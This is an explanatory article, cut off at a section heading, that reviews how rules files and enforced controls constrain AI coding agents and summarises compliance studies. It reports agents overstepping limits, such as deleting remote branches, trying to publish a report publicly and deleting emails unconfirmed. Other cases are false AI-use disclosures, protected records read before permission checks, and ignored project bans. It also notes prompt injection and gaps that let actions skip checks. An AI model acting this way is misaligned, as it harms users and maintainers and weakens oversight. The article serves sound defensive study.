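# How reliably rules and permission systems constrain AI coding agents

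## How coding agents act and what limits can be set on them

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the result before choosing the next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two well-known examples. Such agents often run on a developer's own machine, which gives them broad access. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal.

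Developers therefore set limits. They write standing instructions for the agent and configure which commands it may run. They approve actions one at a time or have a second model do so. They can also restrict which files, networks and accounts the agent can access. How reliable each limit is depends largely on where it applies in the agent's working cycle.

### The working cycle

The model itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It also assembles the context, which Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, define as the complete input to a single model call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, and other coding agents follow much the same one:

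1. The harness assembles the context from the user's request, the standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the history of the session.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action.
3. The harness checks the tool call against whatever limits apply and, if it passes, executes it.
4. The harness adds the output to the context and calls the model again.

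The cycle ends when the model answers without requesting another action. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests. Over four passes, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls.

An agent can continue after a tool call is refused. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ends the turn when a user rejects a permission prompt in the main conversation without adding a comment. In other cases, the harness usually returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A limit may therefore have to withstand a series of varied attempts at the same goal.

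### Where each limit acts

| Limit | What it is | Point in the cycle | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file | Plain-text instructions, in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | In the context, before the model chooses | The model |
| Permission rule | A setting that allows, asks about or denies tool calls matching a pattern | Between tool call and execution | The harness, by matching |
| Hook | A user-written program that the harness runs before or after a tool call | Mostly between tool call and execution | The program |
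| Approval prompt | A request to accept or reject one tool call | Between tool call and execution | A person |
| Automated reviewer | A second model that allows or blocks tool calls | Between tool call and execution | The second model |
| Sandbox | Limits on files, processes and network access | During execution | The operating system or container |
| Credentials | The keys and accounts available to the agent | At the outside service | That service |

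Unlike everything below it in the table, the rules file works only if the model follows it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

The same limit can be both advice to the model and an enforced restriction. Codex opens each session with a message describing the sandbox to the model. The message helps the model avoid some attempts that would fail, but the sandbox applies even if the model ignores the message. Automated reviewers make the distinction between advice and enforcement slightly less clear. The reviewer in Claude Code also reads the user's messages, so "don't push" typed into the chat is both advice to the agent and grounds for the reviewer to block a push. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that such a boundary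 can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran a small test of an imposed limit. Three coding agents worked with their approval prompts switched off, behind a gate that filtered requests to a mock web service without using a model. An agent attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every such request. In 7 of 45 further runs without the gate, requests of the same kind reached the service. A script error left the gate in place in every run that tested the rules file against the web service. The experiment therefore lacks the comparison Dhuri most wanted and cannot show what the file would have achieved there alone.

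Public projects give coding agents written advice far more often than they set enforced limits. Galster and colleagues found 2,853 GitHub repositories with configuration for coding agents. Of these, 2,586 had a rules file or similar context file, 290 had a settings file (where Claude Code, for example, stores its permission rules) and 42 had hooks. The count leaves out settings that developers keep on their own machines, so it probably understates the use of enforced limits, but that omission alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

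### One request and seven limits

Git, the version-control system used by most software projects, lets developers keep parallel lines of work called branches. Branches can be local, stored on one person's machine, or remote, stored on a server that the whole team uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local branches.

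If the rules file had contained the line "never delete remote branches unless the user names them", the model would have had that line in its context when it chose the command, and this might well have prevented the deletion. But the model could still have treated the user's request as the permission the rule required. And quite possibly nobody would have thought to write the rule before the first such accident.

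Git carries out a remote deletion as a push, the operation that sends changes to the server. A deny rule on push commands would therefore have stopped the usual form of the deletion, but also every ordinary push. An ask rule would have required the user to approve each push. A narrower pattern, aimed only at deletions, would allow ordinary pushes but catch only the wordings its author had thought of. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule for shell commands covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. A pattern also cannot account for whether the user meant a local or a remote deletion.

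A hook can do more because it is an ordinary program. It could look up the branches that the command would delete and refuse if any contained unmerged work. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply-chain security for coding agents, contrasts hooks with prompting because the harness runs hooks at fixed points, whatever the model's judgement. When a hook blocks a command, the model receives the hook's message instead of the command's output and can retry with a corrected call. Here the message could be an instruction to delete only local branches. But someone has to anticipate the problem and write the hook in advance.

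An approval prompt lets the user, the only one who knows what the request meant, reject a command before it runs. But the user sees only the command's text, and its effect can depend on things outside that text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a build command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because the projects define "clean" differently. The same problem arises when a command deletes branches by pattern, if the prompt shows the pattern but not the branches that match it.

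The automated reviewer in Claude Code compares the command with what the user asked for. Anthropic states that the reviewer would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user might have meant local branches. This statement is weaker evidence than a measured result, since Anthropic offers the case as an illustration of what it designed the reviewer to block. The request "Delete the old branches on the server" would be harder to judge because it authorises remote deletion but doesn't specify which branches count as old.

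A sandbox controls access to files, processes and network connections, so it treats a branch deletion like any other connection to the Git server. Wu and colleagues note that the Codex sandbox disables the network by default. That would block the deletion, but also any legitimate exchange with the server. Claude Code's sandbox allows connections to approved domains, so once a team approves its Git server to let the agent push finished work, the sandbox also lets deletions through. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them, but these checkpoints do not cover remote systems, so the harness cannot undo the deletions.

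The server enforces the limits on an agent's credentials. If the agent's key permits only reading, the server refuses to delete a branch. But an agent that has to push its work needs a key that permits writing, which commonly also permits deleting branches. The server can protect particular branches whatever the harness allows, but protecting only the main branch would leave the old ones exposed. The sandbox and the credentials hold however the agent words a command but, like a permission rule, they cannot take the user's intention into account.

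### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

One of the four causes Anthropic distinguishes is overreach, which it calls overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The reviewer stopped it.

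In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a file, web page or tool output to redirect the agent. The remaining case is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

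Real cases do not always fit one category. Anthropic attributes one case in its log, the deletion of remote branches, to overreach, but it also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds more like an honest mistake.

How well a rules file works depends a good deal on the cause. A clear sentence about remote branches may well correct an agent that has misread a request. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text is in the same context as that sentence and may override it, and a model with its own goal would have a reason to disregard the rule. Limits outside the model depend less on the cause because they act on the tool call, and Anthropic concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. The cause can still matter if a person or a reviewing model reads the agent's own justification, which can persuade them, so Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from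 its reviewer.

### Measuring a limit

The basic measure for written rules is the compliance rate, which is the share of cases in which an agent did what a rule required. A check that allows or blocks actions needs two measures. Its miss rate (false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Making a check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

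A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, while its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. The different denominators matter when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are dangerous. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% stops 9 of the 10, but it also blocks about 20 of the 990 acceptable calls. About two thirds of its blocks are therefore errors, even though both rates look low.

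Neither rate counts the actions that never reach the check. Coverage is the share that do. If coverage refers to dangerous actions in particular, then

share of dangerous actions stopped = coverage × (1 − miss rate).

Take 100 dangerous actions and two imaginary checks:

| Miss rate | Coverage | Reach the check | Stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 19 | 81 |
| 30% | 90% | 90 | 63 | 37 |

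The check with the much higher miss rate prevents more than three times as much harm as the other. If the other check missed nothing, it would stop only one more action.

A check that covers only a small share of an agent's actions is not necessarily flawed. Claude Code's reviewer skips most file reads and most edits inside the project, on the reasoning that reads change nothing and developers can inspect edits through version control. The problem arises when dangerous actions take a path that the check does not cover. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and external tools that a user connects must enforce their own limits.

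Approvals granted early in the cycle can also prevent a later check from running. Developers who build their own agents on Claude Code can supply a function that approves or rejects calls, but Anthropic warns that a call already approved by an allow rule never reaches it. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules when its automated reviewer is on, because they would let the commands most capable of damage skip review.

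Users can turn off some checks entirely. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Deny rules and hooks still apply in those sessions, but almost no actions trigger an approval prompt, so wording the prompts better or reading them more carefully would make hardly any difference.

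## Rules files: how they reach the model and how often they are followed

A rules file can fail because its text is missing from the model's context when the agent acts, or because the model has the text and doesn't follow it. Vendor documentation explains how text goes missing. Several experiments measure how often agents follow the rules they have read, but the two most controlled ones test only a harmless comment in the code.

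### How the text gets into the context

A Claude Code user can have several CLAUDE.md files active at once. Anthropic lists one that an organisation installs on every machine, one in the user's home directory, one in the project, and a private CLAUDE.local.md that stays out of version control. When a session starts, the harness collects these files and any in the directories above the one where the user launched it. It joins them into a single text, ordered from broadest to most specific, so project instructions come after personal ones. But no file overrides another, so if a personal rule and a project rule conflict, the model may follow either.

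The harness passes this text to the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions). Anthropic warns that it cannot guarantee the model will follow the instructions strictly, especially if they are vague or conflicting.

Some instructions load later in the session. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory loads only when the agent reads, writes or edits another file there. Developers can also attach rules to a file pattern, so that they load only when the agent works with a matching file. This saves space in the context, but a rule can be missing when it is needed. Suppose a folder of database scripts has its own CLAUDE.md with the rule "never delete these files". If the agent runs a shell command that removes the whole folder without having opened anything inside it, the rule may never have loaded.

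A rules file can also go unread because of its name. Most coding agents look for AGENTS.md, while Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. Recent versions of Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, but by default only if they find no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md counts as a CLAUDE.md, so a developer who creates one for personal preferences stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md on their own machine. Some projects work around this by adding a CLAUDE.md with a written instruction to read AGENTS.md, but the model then sees the rules only if it opens the file. An import line is safer because the harness inserts the text of AGENTS.md.

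Claude Code can also cut off very long files. It loads the main files whole, up to 4 MiB, but files loaded on demand have a lower limit, which is 40,000 characters for a model with a 200,000-token context. If a file exceeds that limit, the model receives the beginning and an instruction to read the rest. Users can ask Claude Code to list the main files it has loaded, or use a hook to log every file as it loads.

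### What a long session loses

When a conversation approaches the model's fixed context limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary. This is called compaction. In Claude Code, the project's main CLAUDE.md survives compaction because the harness reads it from disk again afterwards. CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories and rules tied to a file pattern return only when the agent next works with a matching file. An instruction that the user typed into the chat isn't stored on disk to be reloaded, so it survives only if the summary includes it.

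A well-known loss of this kind involved a general-purpose agent, not a coding agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on a full email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. By Yue's account, the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction. The explanation is Yue's own, but it fits how compaction works.

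Claude Code would have reloaded the same instruction after compaction if it had been in the project's main CLAUDE.md, but the model could still have ignored it. Users also don't always know where an instruction is saved. When someone asks Claude Code to remember something, it normally saves it in its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory, rather than in CLAUDE.md. Later sessions load only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, and most helper agents that the main agent starts don't receive the notes.

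### What developers write

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main directory. Of these, 26.3% had at least one, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The median set of instructions was 818 words. On average, a little over half of the statements were rules, and the rest described the project or pointed to things such as commands. The rules mostly concerned coding conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. The most common specific subject was checking work before declaring it done, which appeared in about half of the repositories with instructions.

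Most repositories with rules files (77.8%) include at least one prohibition, but prohibitions make up only 15.8% of a repository's directives on average. Most directives (74.0%) come without a reason. Zarzycki used language models to classify the statements and then checked 60 by hand. The models' labels matched the manual ones in about 82% of cases for whether a statement was a description or a rule, but in at most half for its subject area, so the ranking of subjects is rough.

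Security rules are rare. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 25,532 rules from 679 files and puts 3.0% in a safety category. That category includes "do not modify unrelated files", which is as much about tidiness as safety. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also lists security among the topics that developers seldom cover.

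Some security guidance in rules files concerns the code the agent writes, not what the agent may do. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rules files for the coding agent Cursor, gives the example "Implement proper nonce verification", a measure against forged web requests. Following this rule would make a website safer, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a branch. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, found that Claude Code had a matching built-in control for only about 4–16% of written security rules, so the harness can enforce few of them.

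Many other rules repeat work that software already does. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found that 62 of 100 popular projects had style rules that a formatter or similar tool would check anyway.

Projects whose developers use different agents may need several files. Most of the repositories in Zarzycki's census that have both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md point one to the other, but 598 keep two files with content of their own. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections in separate files and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. For example, one file in the location-tracking application Dawarich specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting and the other specifies Biome, so two developers' agents could follow different rules on the same task.

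### Why the files grow

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Developers rarely pruned these files, and two thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that each removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti could follow through a rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

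Chakrabarti's explanation is that developers forget why an instruction is there. If someone adds a line to correct an agent's mistake without recording the mistake, nobody can later tell whether deleting the line would bring the mistake back. Testing instructions by removing them one at a time is unreliable, because two may cover the same requirement. Each then looks unnecessary when removed alone, and the damage appears only when both are gone. In the worst case, a maintainer would have to test every combination, which for 39 instructions means 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

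The histories fit this account reasonably well. Older instructions were less likely to be deleted, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers mostly deleted instructions because they were out of date. This evidence is correlational, so Chakrabarti also ran a simulation in which models maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds, trying to satisfy requirements they could not see. The set ended at more than three times the necessary size without notes on why each instruction was there, but only 1.4% above the necessary size with them. Both versions satisfied 44.0% of the hidden requirements. Claude Code users could already keep such notes as HTML comments in CLAUDE.md, which the harness removes before the model sees the text.

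Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded change for 40.4% of the files in their sample, so not every file grows like this. However, they relied on pull requests in an existing dataset and may have missed changes made outside those pull requests.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026), a case study, tracked the rules in a personal repository that three agent tools edited daily. The main AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. It shrank after Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped its size, but rules moved into other files that agents load on demand. Total rule text grew from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366 within three weeks. A manual clean-up cut it by about a third, but it started growing again straight away.

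Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed old failures with and without the fixes that followed them. One fix was a written rule to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it in all three runs without the rule. Another fix was a rule against inflated time estimates, but the older Sonnet 4.5 inflated its estimates in two of three runs both with and without the rule. Three runs per condition can't settle much, but the two cases suggest how a file might accumulate rules that have no effect, because the model either no longer needs them or never followed them.

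### Does length reduce compliance?

Anthropic advises users to keep each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines and says that longer files reduce adherence. Dos Santos and colleagues found that 42% of the files they examined exceeded this limit. McMillan (2026) tested the advice directly in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*.

In a CLAUDE.md file, McMillan instructed Claude Code to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". In each session, Claude Code carried out one of five programming tasks, and a script checked each function in the result for the comment. The study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so any comment that appeared was a response to the file.

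Four features of the files varied:

| Feature | What McMillan compared | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7% at the top, 61.8% at the bottom |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, and with further files in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

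None of these differences was statistically detectable. The analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradiction had little or no effect. It was less conclusive for position and number of files, where effects smaller than about six percentage points remain possible.

So within this range, a longer file did not make the agent more likely to miss a given line. But McMillan measured compliance with only one instruction and treated the rest of the file as padding, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can satisfy all 39 instructions in a typical file at once. Chakrabarti cites research in which models follow instructions less well as the number of constraints rises, and McMillan's experiment does not contradict it.

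The task affected compliance far more than the rules file did. Sonnet 4.6 marked 84.4% of functions when building a button component and 45.1% when restructuring an existing sidebar. With an identical file, Opus 4.6, the more capable model, complied 12.8 percentage points less often than Sonnet 4.6.

### Repetition

Compliance also fell during a session. On average, the odds of compliance dropped by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 69% by the eleventh function and 56% by the twenty-first. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern, so it needs replication. The decline varied by task, from about 17% per function in the dashboard task to no overall decline in a task on user login.

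Even if an agent's compliance rate stays steady, its chance of breaking a rule at least once grows with the number of times the rule applies. If the agent complies with probability p each time and failures are independent, it complies n times in a row with probability pⁿ. At 98% per function, it gets through 20 functions without an omission only 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. To reach 90% for the same 20 functions, it would have to comply about 99.5% of the time per function.

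The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If the agent instead ignores the rule completely in 2% of sessions and follows it perfectly in the rest, the compliance rate per function is still 98%, but 98% of sessions have no omissions.

McMillan's data look much more like intermittent compliance within sessions than like sessions that follow or break the rule throughout. In the main set of 1,150 sessions, 756 had at least one omission, meaning a function the agent left unmarked. Two of the five tasks involved about one function per session and produced only about 82 omissions in total, so they account for at most that many of the 756 sessions. That leaves at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three longer tasks with an omission. Among sessions with an omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still marked 55.0% of the functions after it.

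Omitting a marker comment one time in twenty is a nuisance, but breaking a rule against deleting remote branches even once is serious. Compliance with that kind of rule should therefore be measured as the probability that the agent gets through a long session without breaking it.

### Does wording matter?

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same marker to compare four ways of phrasing a rule. The researchers took 86 tasks from ten repositories that already had a rules file and added one line to the end of each file. The direct version told the agent to add the comment "# @tracked" to every Python function it added or modified. Another justified the rule by saying that an audit system used the marker. A conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and a prohibitive one began "Never add or modify a Python function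 without the comment". The researchers ran each combination of task, wording and model three times.

| Model and harness | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

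These figures are not comparable with McMillan's, because Tsuchida and colleagues counted a session as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment. If each session involved three relevant functions and failures were independent, an agent that added the comment to 92% of functions would comply in only 78% of sessions.

Conditional wording lowered compliance compared with direct wording for both Claude models and gpt-oss-120b, but no wording was best for every model. Giving a reason made no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. So Zarzycki's finding that most directives give no reason doesn't clearly mean that developers write them badly, at least for compliance.

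The study used a single sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences. It also ran the two open-weight models only in qwen-code, so it is unclear whether the models or the harness caused their very low scores. Even so, if a team shares one AGENTS.md among several agents, a line that Opus 5 follows most of the time may have almost no effect for a colleague who uses a different model.

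### What a marker comment can't show

The marker suits an experiment because software can detect it, no agent adds it by chance, and every agent can understand it. Omitting it has no consequences for the agent, and including it doesn't interfere with the task. The experiments therefore measure something close to whether an agent remembers a minor instruction while it works on something else.

The 78% for Opus 5 is not an estimate of how often it would follow a security rule, because compliance with a rule against a dangerous action could be higher or lower. A model may already avoid destructive commands without any rule, which would make compliance look better. But the forbidden action may also be the easiest way to finish the task, and a rule to stop work altogether directly conflicts with the task.

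OctoBench (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions while working in a repository, gives some evidence on other instructions. Tsuchida and colleagues report from it that agents complied with individual policies in 79.75% to 85.64% of cases. An agent can follow each rule most of the time and still follow all of them in few tasks. If ten rules apply to a task and failures are independent, the agent has between about a 10% and 21% chance of following all ten at these rates.

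### Prohibitions and positive advice

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should write rules about what an agent must not do instead of what it should do. They measured whether Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, fixed real software bugs, but not whether it obeyed the rules.

On 58 tasks of medium difficulty, the agent solved 50.0% without a rules file and between 56.9% and 63.8% with one. The content of the file hardly seemed to matter. Files picked at random did as well as a carefully chosen set (both 63.8%), and rules for the wrong kind of programming also helped. No single comparison was statistically significant, but the agent did better with all seven kinds of file than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having instructions makes the model work more carefully.

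The finding about prohibitions comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers removed one rule at a time from a set of 18 and measured the success rate on 35 tasks. Removing any one of three prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", lowered it by more than five percentage points. Removing any one of four positive instructions, such as "follow code style", raised it by more than five points. Removing any one of the other 11 rules, two of which were prohibitions, made little difference.

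Seven rules are weak evidence for a general principle. The pattern disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. Only the rule against unrelated refactoring had a statistically significant effect on its own, and that effect would not remain significant after correcting for the number of rules tested. The rule against installing new software packages was one of the three helpful prohibitions, but in another test, where it was the only rule in the file, the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it could usually solve. Chance could explain some of those failures, since the agent also failed about 12% of those tasks when it retried them without any rules.

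Rules files can also make an agent worse at its work. In the programming part of Dhuri's experiment, the file lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests by a third, while the scores of three other agents changed by less than 2.5 points.

Tsuchida and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 followed the prohibitive wording in only 17.3% of sessions. This doesn't contradict the other study's finding about prohibitions, because that study measured whether rules improved agents' results, while Tsuchida and colleagues measured whether agents followed them. A rule against unrelated refactoring can improve an agent's results even if the agent doesn't always obey it, and an agent can add every marker comment and still fail to fix the bug.

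The prohibitions also differ in what they require. An agent obeys "do not refactor unrelated code" by leaving code alone, but "never add or modify a Python function without the comment" requires it to remember to add something. Most security rules, such as "never delete remote branches", are of the first type. Neither study measured how often agents obey security rules, so Sonnet 5's low figure doesn't justify leaving them out, nor does the success of "do not refactor" justify relying on them.

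## Rules in situations their authors did not foresee

A rule that every function needs a marker comment requires no interpretation. Rules about what an agent may delete, publish or contribute are less clear-cut, because their authors can't list every situation the agent will meet. Lawmakers have the same difficulty, and legal philosophy has a standard example of it.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases that the wording alone does not settle. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he traced this to two human limits. Rule makers cannot foresee every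 combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they never considered. Someone who wrote the park rule with cars in mind has not yet weighed quiet in the park against a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule might not object to it.

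Both problems arise in a rules file. Suppose it contains the line "do not edit production configuration". Changing the live server's settings is a core case. Editing a template that a script uses to generate those settings is in the penumbra. If a password has leaked into the live settings and the user asks the agent to remove it, the rule clearly applies, but its author might well have wanted an exception.

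Legal theorists also distinguish precise rules from broad standards. A speed limit is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) explains the difference by timing. Lawmakers settle a rule's content in advance, whereas a court settles a standard's content when it judges a particular case. For a coding agent, "never overwrite the history of the main branch" is close to a rule, and "do nothing that could destroy a colleague's work" is a standard. The rule is easy to check, but it misses every other way of destroying work. The standard covers situations nobody foresaw, but the model has to judge them itself, and no court reviews its judgement before the command runs.

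Experiments published in 2026 cover four kinds of hard case: nobody pointed the agent to the rule, the rule forbids the task itself, two rules conflict, or the user left the agent's authority implicit or later changed it.

### A rule nobody pointed the agent to

Many open-source projects now restrict contributions made with AI. The rules are often in a contributing guide or in the template for pull requests (proposals to merge a change), where a human contributor would look. A harness normally loads only AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so the agent sees the guide or template only if it opens them.

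Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents follow projects' rules on AI contributions. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, consists of 106 real issues, such as bug reports, from 49 repositories with such rules. Each agent received an issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and had to produce the code changes and a pull request description. A script and a judging model then checked the run against one of the project's rules. Some rules banned AI contributions. Others required the contributor to disclose AI use, run certain checks before submitting, or leave a step to a person.

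The agent opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 (3.5%) of the 347 unaided runs in which the harness did not load that rule. Of the 248 violations in unaided runs, 242 happened without the agent opening the policy.

Yang and colleagues also tried three ways to help the agents comply. The first was to add one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that the project had an AI policy, and the second was to quote the rule itself there. The third was to let the agent finish and then tell it once which rule it had broken. The ranges below cover the four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column includes runs that complied from the start.

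| What the rule requires | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Decline banned work | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | not estimated | not estimated | 0–33% |

Feedback led the agents to make most of the missing disclosures and run nearly all the missing checks. Quoting the rule in advance improved disclosure for three of the four agents but made almost no difference to checks. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs whether or not it had the rule, so its high score reflects its usual behavior rather than compliance with the rule.

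Some of the disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and in some runs the agent ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. Yang and colleagues point out that the harness already has the name of the running model and could fill in the disclosure itself.

An agent can also break a rule while it is still finding out what the rules are. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) studied this with agents that handle payments and customer records, not code. Each of the 100 tasks in its main set has two versions with the same request, which the company's records show to be authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. An agent passes only if it completes the authorised version and does nothing forbidden in the other. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the time.

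In 78.3% of the 1,115 violations in the unauthorised versions, the agent read a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to open it. In only 9.3% had the agent already gathered the evidence it needed and then made the wrong decision. These shares depend on the choice of tasks, since 42 of the 100 tasks restrict reading and Zhao and Lin used trial runs to decide which tasks to keep.

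In a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a short list of the checks to make, without revealing their results. Success rates rose from 31–86%, depending on the model, to 97–100%. The models could apply the rules once they knew which ones mattered. But someone had to know in advance which checks the task would need, so the list helps when an agent overlooks a rule but doesn't solve the problem of situations the rule's author did not foresee.

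Coding agents have an equivalent problem with files that contain passwords and keys. If an agent opens one while exploring a project and only afterwards reads that the file is off limits, the contents are already in its context.

### A rule that forbids the task

The results were worst where a project banned AI contributions. In RepoComplianceBench, none of the four agents refused on policy grounds in any of the 118 unaided runs, and they hardly ever opened the policies. Even when Yang and colleagues quoted the ban in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 declined in only 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents declined in none of 86.

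Feedback after the event was little more effective. When the researchers told each agent that the project banned AI contributions and asked it to withdraw its work, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none of 30. These few cases contradict the abstract's statement that agents never refused in any condition, but refusal was certainly rare.

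Each agent had few runs. Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%. For rules that leave a step to a person, each agent had only 9 or 10 valid runs, and zero out of nine is compatible with a rate of up to 33.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work and resist instructions that undo it. This fits the contrast between adding a disclosure and withdrawing a finished patch, but it doesn't explain why agents ignored a ban that was in their context before there was any work to undo.

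The agents may instead have given the user's request more authority than the ban. A user who asks for a bug fix is instructing the agent directly, while the ban comes from the project's maintainers, whom the agent isn't working for. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a tendency to finish the job. The result is the same for maintainers either way, and Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as an automated check that blocks the merge or a required human review.

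### Two rules that clash

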